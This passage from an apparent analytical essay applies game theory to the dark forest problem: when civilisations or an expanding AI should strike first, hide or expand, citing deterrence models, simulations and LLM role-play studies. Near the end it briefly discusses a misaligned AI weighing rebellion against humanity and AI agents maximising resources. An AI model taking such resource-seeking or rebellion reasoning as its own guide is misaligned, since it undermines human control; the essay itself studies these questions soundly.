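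The more the agent cares about survival, the less fear it takes to make it strike, because a larger *M* shrinks the last term. But the threshold never falls below 1 − *q*, because a failed strike is also likely to get the agent killed.

Under this formula, either war or peace can be stable. In the earlier example about hiding, 6 per cent of neighbours were dangerous whatever anyone else did. If all the others hold back, an agent faces a 6 per cent chance of attack, which is below the 21 per cent threshold, so it should hold back too. If all the others strike, it is certain to be attacked and should strike. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Striking becomes the better choice once more than about 16 per cent of the agents that are not inherently dangerous would strike.

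The table shows how the outcome changes with *q*, keeping the same launch cost and the same 6 per cent.

| Chance that a strike succeeds | Chance of attack above which striking is better | Outcome among agents that are not dangerous in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 100% | Nobody strikes, even if an attack is certain |
| 30% | 73% | War or peace; waiting is the safer choice |
| 80% | 21% | War or peace; striking is the safer choice |
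| 99% | 2% | War only |

"Safer" here means better for an agent that thinks the others are as likely to strike as to wait. When launching takes very few resources, striking is safer if *q* is above about 47 per cent. Ou also proves that if each side has a slightly inaccurate estimate of *q*, both will make the safer choice. An agent whose estimate is exactly at the threshold for striking must think the other's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own, and so that the other is as likely to strike as to wait.

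Harmless neighbours can escape Liu's chain of suspicion, which seems to make peace impossible, if they compare their risks before striking. An agent with a threshold of 21 per cent would not strike when it saw a 6 per cent danger, so the chain would stop there. If every agent instead struck with a probability equal to the danger it saw, the estimated danger would climb from 6 per cent to 12, then 17, and eventually to certainty. Fear could also spread if some agents were nervous enough to strike with almost no provocation.

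The formula overstates the benefit of striking when the agents are far apart. It assumes that a successful strike removes the danger, but a target 100 light-years away has at least a century to launch its own attack before the strike arrives. Destroying the target would not stop weapons it had already launched. A first strike works best against a neighbour that has not noticed the attacker, but that neighbour is also the least likely to be planning an attack.

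### Survivors and witnesses

An attacker may face reprisals from survivors and from others who saw the attack. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) takes the idea of deterrence through mutual assured destruction (MAD) from the Cold War, when some American planners proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it had built many nuclear weapons. To escape punishment, the attacker has to identify every important target, hit them all, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. Every other civilisation must also be unable or unwilling to respond. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each of these four conditions, its chance of being punished is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. At 90 per cent, the chance rises to 34 per cent.

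Distance makes such confidence hard to justify. Korhonen estimates that even if a million civilisations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. An attacker's information would then be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. An attack that reached Earth in 2026, for example, would be based on information from 1626 or earlier. A neighbour that looks weak could also be bait set by a stronger civilisation to identify and destroy aggressors.

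The attacker would also have to kill nearly everyone. Korhonen says 5,000 survivors growing at 1 per cent a year could reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years, but that is still a short time for an attacker that wanted to remove a rival permanently.

Korhonen argues that a civilisation nobody can ever harm gains no security by attacking, while one that others can harm has to fear retaliation. The exception is a neighbour that could destroy us safely today but worries about what we may become. Korhonen compares its position with that of the United States before the first Soviet bomb. Aliens that found us through our radio signals would need forces ready within about 100 light-years to attack in time, because after this century we may be living in space and building starships. An AI that grew much faster than humanity would leave attackers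 less time.

An 18.5 per cent chance of punishment does not always deter an attack. If strikes succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent that is 50 per cent sure it will be attacked faces a 40 per cent chance of death if it waits. Korhonen argues from human experience that states are deterred by much smaller losses, citing a standard of deterrence equivalent to losing roughly 8 per cent of the American population. But those states could usually expect to survive if they did nothing, while a civilisation that fears attack might not.

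The more civilisations witness an attack, the more likely it is that at least one will respond. If 30 civilisations could see the attack and each had a 2 per cent chance of responding, the chance of at least one response would be about 45 per cent. Korhonen thinks the most dangerous witnesses might be the attacker's own colonies, because they compete with it for the same kinds of habitat and might suffer in any retaliation against it.

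Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, use the likely number of civilisations to argue against the Hobbesian trap. If we found one neighbour nearby, there would probably be many others that we had not found. If that spacing is typical, one civilisation within 100 light-years suggests nearly two million in a galaxy of the size Korhonen assumes. Something may be preventing them from destroying each other. If we and our neighbour both reasoned this way, neither would expect an attack or need to strike first.

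How much this should reassure a visible agent depends on what prevents attacks, which Jebari and Asker leave open. A conspicuous newcomer may be safe too if civilisations hold back because they fear witnesses, but not if they survive because they all hide. The neighbour's history would help to distinguish these cases, since one that had been conspicuous for a million years would be much better evidence of safety than one whose first radio signals had just reached us.

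Borisenko suggests that the peace comes from a network of civilisations that defend each other, so that only a young and badly misguided one would strike first. Allies 50 light-years away could not arrive in time to stop an attack, but they could punish it. The threat of punishment deters only an attacker that knows or suspects the alliance exists, and a network that stayed quiet might not be noticed until too late. *Dark Forest Theory* also shows that extra neighbours make attacking less attractive, because they are witnesses, but strengthen the case for hiding, because each is a possible attacker.

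### What an unseen agent could change

An agent cannot know how many undetected witnesses there are, so Dam asks how likely they must be before they undermine the case for striking. Dam starts with an example in which that case looks overwhelming because the agent has located a neighbour that it knows will attack it repeatedly.

The example has three time steps, and the agent decides in the first. The neighbour's attacks begin in the second step and kill the agent 99 per cent of the time. The agent can strike from the first step, and its strikes work 90 per cent of the time. In each step, the agent also has a 10 per cent chance of dying from other causes.

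| | Chance of being alive at the start of step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 100% | 90% | 73% | 2.63 |
| Neither strike nor collaborate | 100% | 90% | 0.8% | 1.91 |

Striking gains the agent 0.72 of a step. Now suppose an unseen watcher would destroy any aggressor. It protects the agent from everything else if the agent holds back, but attacks the agent if it strikes. Holding back then gives the agent almost 2.8 steps and striking about 1.9, so striking loses 0.9 of a step.

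Let *w* be the probability of this second situation. Striking is still better on average if

0.72(1 − *w*) > 0.9*w*,

which means that *w* must be below about 0.445. Dam proves that no other behaviour by unseen agents could be worse for the case for striking. An agent that puts the chance of any unseen agent acting at 0.445 or less should therefore strike, whatever else it believes. "Acting" here means attacking the agent, helping it or striking the aggressor. Above 0.445, the right choice depends on what the agent expects the unseen agents to do.

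The limit falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over two hundred. Over two hundred steps, striking the aggressor gains the agent only about seven steps of life, because other causes would probably kill it soon. A protector that shielded it from those causes could add almost 180 steps, so even a small chance of losing such a protector can outweigh the benefit of the strike.

The steep fall comes from allowing for a nearly perfect protector. If unseen agents might attack but would never help, the limit barely changes with the number of later steps. It is 0.471 for two, 0.473 for six and 0.474 for two hundred. If every unseen agent is too far away for its response to arrive before the fifth later step, the limit over six later steps rises from 0.398 to 0.768.

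Dam's theorem rules out any argument for destroying neighbours on sight that leaves out how likely others are to intervene. It does not show that striking is usually a mistake. An agent could be 90 per cent sure that somebody was watching and still do best to strike, if it thought the watcher would not care. The same kind of limit applies to advice to hold back.

Dam even constructs a case in which revealing itself protects an agent. A strong hunter has one attack left and plans to use it on the agent. The agent strikes a harmless neighbour, which reveals it to a weak hunter that will attack first but has only a 10 per cent chance of killing it. The strong hunter is now slightly less likely to find the agent alive, so it chooses another target. The agent can expect to survive 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing. This works only because the strong hunter values the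 agent slightly more than the other target before the strike and slightly less afterwards. An agent could hardly plan on such a coincidence, but the example shows that being seen need not increase the danger from every hunter.

### What happens in simulations

Silence spread in both of the *Dark Forest Theory* simulations described earlier, but attacks spread much less consistently. In the first simulation, each strike may expose the attacker to everyone else. Seven in ten strikes succeed, so striking is the safer choice according to the formula. Yet the habit of striking fell to at most 2 per cent among the non-hostile civilisations in all 12 runs.

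Most victims had not noticed their attackers, so the attackers removed little danger by destroying them, and strikes that failed or were visible brought reprisals. Striking survived as a strategy only when Ou made 30 per cent of civilisations hostile, raised the success rate to 95 per cent and made strikes invisible to third parties. Even then, strikers were a majority of the non-hostile civilisations in only four of the 12 runs.

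In the second simulation, civilisations grow, learn from the attacks they see and use Ou's formulas to make decisions. Non-hostile civilisations struck 68 per cent of those they found that were no more than a fifth of their own size, and 60 per cent of those between a fifth and half their size. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affected the share of all discoveries that led to a strike.

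| Version of the simulation | Share of discovered civilisations that a typical non-hostile one struck |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 36% |
| No hostile civilisations | 37% |
| No sudden jumps in capability | 18% |
| Each strike has a 60 per cent chance of exposing the attacker to everyone | 14% |
| Civilisations keep their initial belief that almost nobody strikes | 14% |
| Striking costs 100 times as much | 1% |
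| All civilisations equal and unable to grow | 0% |

The second row is the most worrying because it means that the strong attack the weak even when nobody is hostile. They attack because they lose almost nothing by it. Only 13 per cent of newcomers survived 100 steps under the standard settings, against 87 per cent when nobody could grow. Making strikes easy to see cut their share by more than half but did not stop them.

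In three other models, an attacker ignores unseen witnesses when deciding whether to strike. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) assumes that everybody knows where everybody else is, attacks arrive instantly, and a weaker target is always destroyed. These assumptions remove most of what would make an attacker hesitate, including delay, failure and the chance that it has missed somebody. According to Dam, a strong civilisation in this model may attack if it expects another to overtake it and does not know the other's intentions. In the model, selfish civilisations always end up in a warlike universe.

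Kwan Hong Tan published two models in September 2026, which Dam also examines. *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian game* involves only two civilisations, so no third party can see an attack. The civilisation that receives a signal strikes if its suspicion passes a threshold. *When does a Dark Forest emerge?* simulates many civilisations that enter and leave a bounded galaxy. Those near an attack can see it and become more hostile, so one attack can encourage others. Tan finds that a dark forest appears under some conditions but not all. However, the attackers in this model consider only retaliation from the target. An attacker that also considered how witnesses would react would have a reason to hold back.

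#### Language models as players

*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin et al., 2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play peaceful, militarist and isolationist civilisations. In one experiment, Earth interacted with a group of three or five civilisations for ten rounds. The paper concludes that the results support Stephen Hawking's warning against revealing our location, because militarists attacked weaker civilisations that they discovered. But the researchers had instructed the militarists to do this, so the attacks are not evidence of what the models would choose.

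When information was delayed, militarists still attacked weaker civilisations at once, but they prepared for war first if the other side seemed equal or stronger. This preparation gave the intended victims time to arm or find allies. With GPT-4, adding the delay changed 62 per cent of the militarists' actions towards others, compared with 21 per cent for pacifists. Xue and colleagues list unbalanced development and heavy losses in defeat as the drawbacks of attacking. They don't mention a penalty for being seen by a third party.

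In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models choose each round whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. Adding a third player raised the chance of war by 16.3 percentage points. This is little evidence against Jebari and Asker on whether witnesses deter attacks, because a witness in this game never gets a chance to respond. A third player is also another potential attacker. If each player had the same independent chance of starting a war, adding a third could raise the chance of war by up to 14.8 points without making anyone more aggressive.

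### Growing in view of the neighbours

For an agent that expands openly, the danger changes as it spreads. Ou's formula gives both sides the same chance of success, but it is easy to separate them. If the attacker's strike succeeds with chance *q*<sub>A</sub> and the target's reply with chance *q*<sub>T</sub>, the attacker should strike when

*r* > 1 − *q*<sub>A</sub> + *K*/(*q*<sub>T</sub>*M*).

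In the earlier example, the threshold is 21 per cent while the expander occupies one planet. Suppose it then settles ten star systems, and an attacker has to destroy all ten to prevent a reply. If each strike has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11 per cent. Ten strikes would also require ten times the resources. The threshold rises above 100 per cent, so a first strike would not be worthwhile even if the attacker expected the expander to attack.

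But expansion also makes neighbours more afraid. If seeing it raised a neighbour's estimate of the danger from 6 to 50 per cent, the neighbour would have good reason to strike the single planet but not the ten systems. Baum and colleagues warned about this vulnerable early stage. It could last longer if the attacker were much stronger, since an attacker with a 99 per cent success rate against each system would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all ten.

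Witnesses might do less to protect an expander than a victim that wasn't expanding. Korhonen expects others to punish an unprovoked attack because it shows that the attacker is dangerous to everyone. But an attack on an agent that was spreading towards its neighbours might look like self-defence, and the witnesses might be relieved. An expander could reduce this risk by visibly stopping at a boundary, though others would need a long time to be sure it had stopped.

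Korhonen thinks a civilisation confined to one star system is the most likely to strike first, because a single attack could destroy it. Such a civilisation may also be the hardest to find. It would have reason to fear even a peaceful probe. By Korhonen's figures, one tonne travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the estimated yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. If a probe hit an inhabited planet by accident, the collision would look like the start of a war.

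Korhonen therefore advises anyone launching a probe to make sure that its destination is uninhabited or that the probe will not seem dangerous to whoever lives there. An expander could follow this advice for neighbours it could see. It could lower the risk from hidden neighbours by sending slow probes on courses that could not end in a collision, but it might not learn that a system was inhabited until after the inhabitants had seen the probe coming.

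## When each strategy is safer, and for which goals

Hiding protects an agent mainly against hunters, which attack whatever they notice, while growing protects it mainly against rival settlers, who may eventually reach it whether or not they know it is there. Most arguments for either strategy address only one of these dangers. A simple calculation can account for both, and even with illustrative numbers, it shows which facts matter most.

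### Weighing hunters against settlers

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | chance of meeting a hunter that strikes what it sees | 1% or 5% |
| *b* | chance that an ordinary expander arrives | 5% or 1% |
| *d* | chance that the hunter destroys a visible expander | 0.5 |
| *δ* | chance that the hunter destroys a hidden agent | 0.05 |
| *u* | chance that the arriving expander destroys or absorbs a small hidden agent | 0.8 |
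| *v* | chance that it destroys or absorbs a large agent (not a speed here) | 0.3 |

Ignoring the small chance of meeting both, an agent that hides has a risk of *aδ* + *bu*, and one that expands openly has a risk of *ad* + *bv*. Hiding is therefore safer when

*a*(*d* − *δ*) > *b*(*u* − *v*).

The left side is the danger from hunters that hiding removes. The right side is the danger from settlers that size removes.

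If *a* is 1 per cent and *b* is 5 per cent, the left side is 0.0045 and the right side is 0.025, so the agent should expand. If the two chances are swapped, the left side is 0.0225 and the right side is 0.005, so it should hide. With these values of the other four terms, the strategies are equally safe when hunters are about 1.1 times as likely as expanders.

Quiet expansion should fall in between. Suppose a hunter has a 10 per cent chance of destroying a quiet expander, and an arriving rival has a 50 per cent chance.

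| Hunters, expanders | Risk if hiding | Risk if expanding openly | Risk if expanding quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5% | 4.05% | 2.00% | 2.60% |
| 3%, 3% | 2.55% | 2.40% | 1.80% |
| 5%, 1% | 1.05% | 2.80% | 1.00% |

On these figures, quiet expansion is the safest choice whenever hunters are between half as likely and six times as likely as expanders. But if the expansion were less quiet, so that a hunter's chance of destroying the expander rose from 10 to 35 per cent, it would not be the safest choice in any row.

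The middle row may describe few real situations, because effective hunters would stop most expanders before they arrived. An agent is more likely to face many hunters and few expanders, or the reverse. But if it thinks the top and bottom rows are equally likely, its average risks are exactly those in the middle row, so quiet expansion still suits an agent that cannot tell which danger is greater.

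### Some dangers come sooner

Which strategy is safer also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In the grabby aliens model by Hanson and colleagues, our first meeting with expanders from other galaxies is at least 200 million years away. A hunter in the Milky Way could act much sooner, because light from the agent would reach it within 100,000 years and a strike at nearly the speed of light would take at most about as long to reach the agent.

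Suppose that there is a 0.1 per cent chance of such a hunter, and that the chance that an expander has arrived grows by one in a billion each year. Over the first 200,000 years, the left side of the inequality is 0.00045 and the right side is 0.0001. The two sides are equal after about 900,000 years, and over ten million years the right side is 11 times as large. An agent that needs to survive for 200,000 years should hide, while one that needs to survive for ten million years should expand if it has to pick one strategy for the whole time.

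### Attack and defence at a distance

Both *d* and *v* depend on whether attacking is easier than defending. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, retelling an AI researcher's analysis, imagines a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. He concludes that a prepared defender would have a strong advantage.

An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy could fire laser beams that arrived without warning, but its targeting information would be five million years old by the time they arrived. It could predict where a star would be after that long, but not a habitat that kept changing course at random. Fast projectiles could correct their aim on the way, but the defender could deflect them with far less energy than it took to launch them. An invasion fleet would have to brake, and its exhaust would reveal it for thousands of years.

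Much of this advantage comes from distance. Suppose a habitat can change its velocity by one kilometre a second in a direction the attacker cannot predict. By the time a beam arrives from Andromeda, the habitat could be anywhere within about 17 light-years of its expected position. If the attacker is only 100 light-years away, its information is 200 years old when the beam arrives, and the habitat must be within 42 AU of its expected position.

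If the nearer attacker spread the Sun's entire output evenly over a disc of that radius, each square metre would receive only about three watts, less than the sunlight that reaches Uranus. But the same beam aimed at the Earth, whose orbit is easy to predict, would deliver enough energy to blow the planet apart in about a week.

An expander's safety therefore depends on how it builds. A Dyson swarm is an easy target because it has to stay around its star. Wiblin recommends extracting hydrogen from stars and sharing it among billions of moving habitats, each with its own fusion reactor. If this lowered *d* from 0.5 to 0.1, expanding would be safer even when hunters were five times as likely as expanders, since the two sides of the inequality would be 0.0025 and 0.005.

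A newcomer has none of this protection. Korhonen calculates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect the heat of a primitive interstellar probe when it was 10 to 20 AU from Earth. If the probe were approaching at 12 per cent of the speed of light, that would give 12 to 24 hours of warning. The early stages of expansion may therefore have a *d* close to 1, and the agent has to survive them before *d* falls.

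The value of *u* is just as uncertain. A settler that took apart every planet and asteroid would probably find anything living on them, and it would have millions of years to search. But it might miss a small, cold machine drifting between the stars, or see no reason to bother with it. Hanson and colleagues assume civilisations that never expand do nothing to block those that do. If *u* were only 0.35, hiding would be safer even when expanders were five times as likely as hunters. If settlers fought large rivals and ignored small ones, *u* could even be lower than *v*, and hiding would be safer against both dangers.

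### Head starts and the limits of technology

A newcomer will probably be younger than anyone it meets. Korhonen cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in our galaxy is 1.8 billion years older than Earth. How much this age gap matters depends on whether technology keeps improving.

If technology reaches a ceiling, an agent that got there 1,000 years ago has weapons as good as those of one that got there a billion years ago. The older agent may still have far more territory, but the newcomer can defend itself effectively with whatever it holds. Korhonen assumes there is a limit at least on how well a civilisation can protect its habitats, and infers that no defence is perfect. Even an ancient attacker therefore has to fear that a younger victim's weapons might get through its defences.

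Without a ceiling, the oldest agent nearby could defeat everyone else. Neither size nor hiding would offer much protection, because its weapons and telescopes would both have improved. Suppose it destroys visible expanders 99 per cent of the time and hidden agents 90 per cent of the time or, if it is instead an expander, overcomes small agents 99 per cent of the time and large ones 95 per cent. The differences in the inequality are then only 0.09 and 0.04, so an agent's choice between hiding and expanding has little effect on its safety, and it should choose based on its other goals.

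The older agent might not know how far ahead it was. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees the sails of pleasure boats off a modern resort and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear. A hunter that worried about making such a mistake would strike less often, which would lower *a*.

Korhonen also points out that a hostile civilisation a billion years old would have had time to put automated sentinels in most star systems, and would be foolish to wait for its victims to develop technology. On this view, the hunters a new AI most needs to worry about are relatively young or have not spread far.

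### A game with a hundred rooms

The comparison so far covers only safety. A game from an online discussion of AI and why we haven't found aliens also includes the size of the prize. A hundred players sit in separate rooms. One is the "big player", but none of them knows which. Each chooses whether to expand or hide.

- If the big player expands, it wins a large prize and everyone else gets nothing.
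- If the big player hides, everyone who hid wins a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing.

If everyone else hides, a player who also hides is certain to get the small prize. A player who expands has a one in 100 chance of being the big player and winning the large prize, and otherwise gets nothing. For a linear agent, which values a prize in proportion to its size, expanding is better only if the large prize is more than 100 times as large as the small one.

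Now suppose everyone else expands. A player can win something only by being the big player. Expanding is better because it gives a one in 100 chance of the large prize, while hiding gives the same chance of the small one.

In general, if a share *s* of the others expand and the large prize is worth *R* small ones, a linear agent should expand when

*R* > 100 − 99*s*.

If *R* is 30, expanding is the better strategy once more than about 71 per cent of the other agents expand. Universal hiding and universal expansion are both stable, and an agent that cannot see its neighbours cannot easily tell which of the two it is in.

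Some contributors hoped that players could coordinate without communicating, by reasoning about how others like them would reason. If all 100 players think alike, they make the same choice. Each gets the small prize if they all hide, or a one in 100 chance of the large prize if they all expand. A linear agent should then expand only if *R* is above 100, the same threshold as when everyone else hides.

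One contributor argued that *R* must be above 100, because hiders leave most starlight unused. If 100 hiders together use less of the galaxy than one expander would, a linear agent should always expand. The contributor also suggested that the winner could share its prize. But the winner would gain nothing from sharing after winning, and a player would have to reveal itself to negotiate a deal beforehand.

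The game leaves out the main safety argument for growing, that being larger can protect a player. A weaker player that expands gets nothing, no matter what the big player does. In the earlier notation, *d*, *u* and *v* all equal 1 and *δ* equals 0. Hiding is therefore never more dangerous than expanding for a weaker player, but only because of the game's rules.

### Goals that value safety over size

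A linear agent will accept enormous risks for a large enough prize, but most people would not. Another comment in the same discussion gives the example of a plan with a 50 per cent chance of settling Mars and a 50 per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that each additional unit is worth less to them than the last. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. Shulman's *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* considered this kind of preference much earlier.

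The next table shows how much risk different agents would accept to hold a million stars instead of one, assuming that an agent with one star is certain to survive by hiding.

| What the agent values | Value of a million stars, compared with one | It should hide if its chance of surviving expansion is below |
|---|---|---|
| Each star equally | 1,000,000 times as much | one in a million |
| The square root of the number of stars | 1,000 times as much | one in 1,000 |
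| A goal that one star satisfies 99 per cent | 1.01 times as much | 99% |
| A goal that one star satisfies completely | the same | 100% |

In the earlier example, where hunters are five times as likely as expanders, a hider's chance of survival is 98.95 per cent and an open expander's is 97.2 per cent, or about 98.2 per cent of the hider's. The first two agents should still expand, because they lose little safety and gain a great deal. The last two should hide. If expanders are five times as likely as hunters, all four should expand, because expanding is both safer and more rewarding.

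Moderate risk aversion therefore makes little difference when the large prize is as big as a galaxy. Suppose the small prize in the hundred-rooms game is one star and the large prize is a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Even an agent that values each prize at the square root of its number of stars would expand while everyone else hid, because it values the galaxy about 316,000 times as much as the star. Only agents that can almost fully achieve their goals with modest resources would hide.

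A bounded goal makes an agent choose the safer strategy, but that may still be expansion if the goal has no time limit. If Bostrom's paperclip AI wants to have made 32 paperclips at least once, it needs to survive only until they are finished, and in that time it has little to fear from settlers in other galaxies. If it wants the paperclips to exist for as long as possible, it has to plan for every settler that might arrive over billions of years, which gives it a strong reason to expand.

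Risk-averse neighbours would also affect which strategy is safer. Forethought argues that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a poor chance of a successful rebellion. Shulman (2010) makes a related point in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* about AIs that might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of it. The worse their odds of winning, the less inclined they are to fight, because cooperation looks better by comparison.

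An expander that met a well-defended rival might reason the same way and settle for a border. It would have less reason to bargain with a small hidden agent it could absorb without a struggle. Risk-averse expanders would therefore lower *v* more than *u*, which favours growing.

### Which to do first

An agent can stop hiding at any time, but some steps in expansion are hard to reverse. It cannot recall light that a Dyson swarm has already emitted, and it may be unable to stop self-copying probes once they have left. This favours hiding first, as long as the delay does not let others take too many resources.

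If the nearest expanders are in distant galaxies, an agent loses very little territory by delaying its own expansion. Suppose an agent that started now would meet a neighbour's settlements in 500 million years, and both expand at the same speed and stop where they meet. Waiting a million years would bring the border about 0.1 per cent closer to the agent. If the same happened in every direction, the agent would lose about 0.3 per cent of its territory. A rival inside the Milky Way could take most of the galaxy in those million years, so the agent would have to be fairly confident that there was no such rival before it chose to wait.

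An agent cannot safely wait to expand until it sees a rival coming. A rival expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion, leaving the agent too little time to claim much space.

Waiting gives the agent time to learn which danger is greater. If it thought the top and bottom rows of the earlier table of risks were equally likely, and could only hide or expand openly, its best choice would carry an average risk of 2.4 per cent. Knowing which row was correct would cut this to about 1.5 per cent. If it could also expand quietly, its average risk would already be down to 1.8 per cent, so knowing the correct row would cut the risk by only about 0.3 percentage points, and the agent would have much less reason to wait.

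If, as Dam assumes, there may always be undetected agents, further searching can reduce *a* but cannot bring it to zero.

Hiding first also postpones the vulnerable early stage of growth without removing it. The delay makes the agent safer only if the agent uses the time well, for example by designing better defences or placing small outposts on unpredictable paths. A ceiling on technology would help, because the agent could slowly reach it using very little power and then expand with the best equipment available. Without a ceiling, rivals with more computers might pull further ahead each year, leaving the agent weaker relative to them than when it started hiding.

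An agent could also take the opposite order, expanding quickly and then going quiet, like the sleeping civilisations that Sandberg and colleagues imagine. It would be large by the time it hid, so it would be better prepared for arriving settlers. But hunters could attack while it was visible, and any that had recorded its light would know where to look after it went quiet.

An AI that went quiet after expanding would also have to leave its new resources idle. That makes sense for safety, but not as a way to get more done. Bennett and colleagues extend their objection to sleeping beyond computing. An agent that wanted to rearrange matter into galaxy-sized works of art would have no more reason to wait for a colder universe than one that wanted to compute.

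They also speculate that a powerful civilisation could convert most of its matter into dark matter, which would preserve it almost unchanged until needed. Nobody knows whether this is possible. If it were, an agent could hold enormous reserves that gave off no light, although their gravity would still be detectable.
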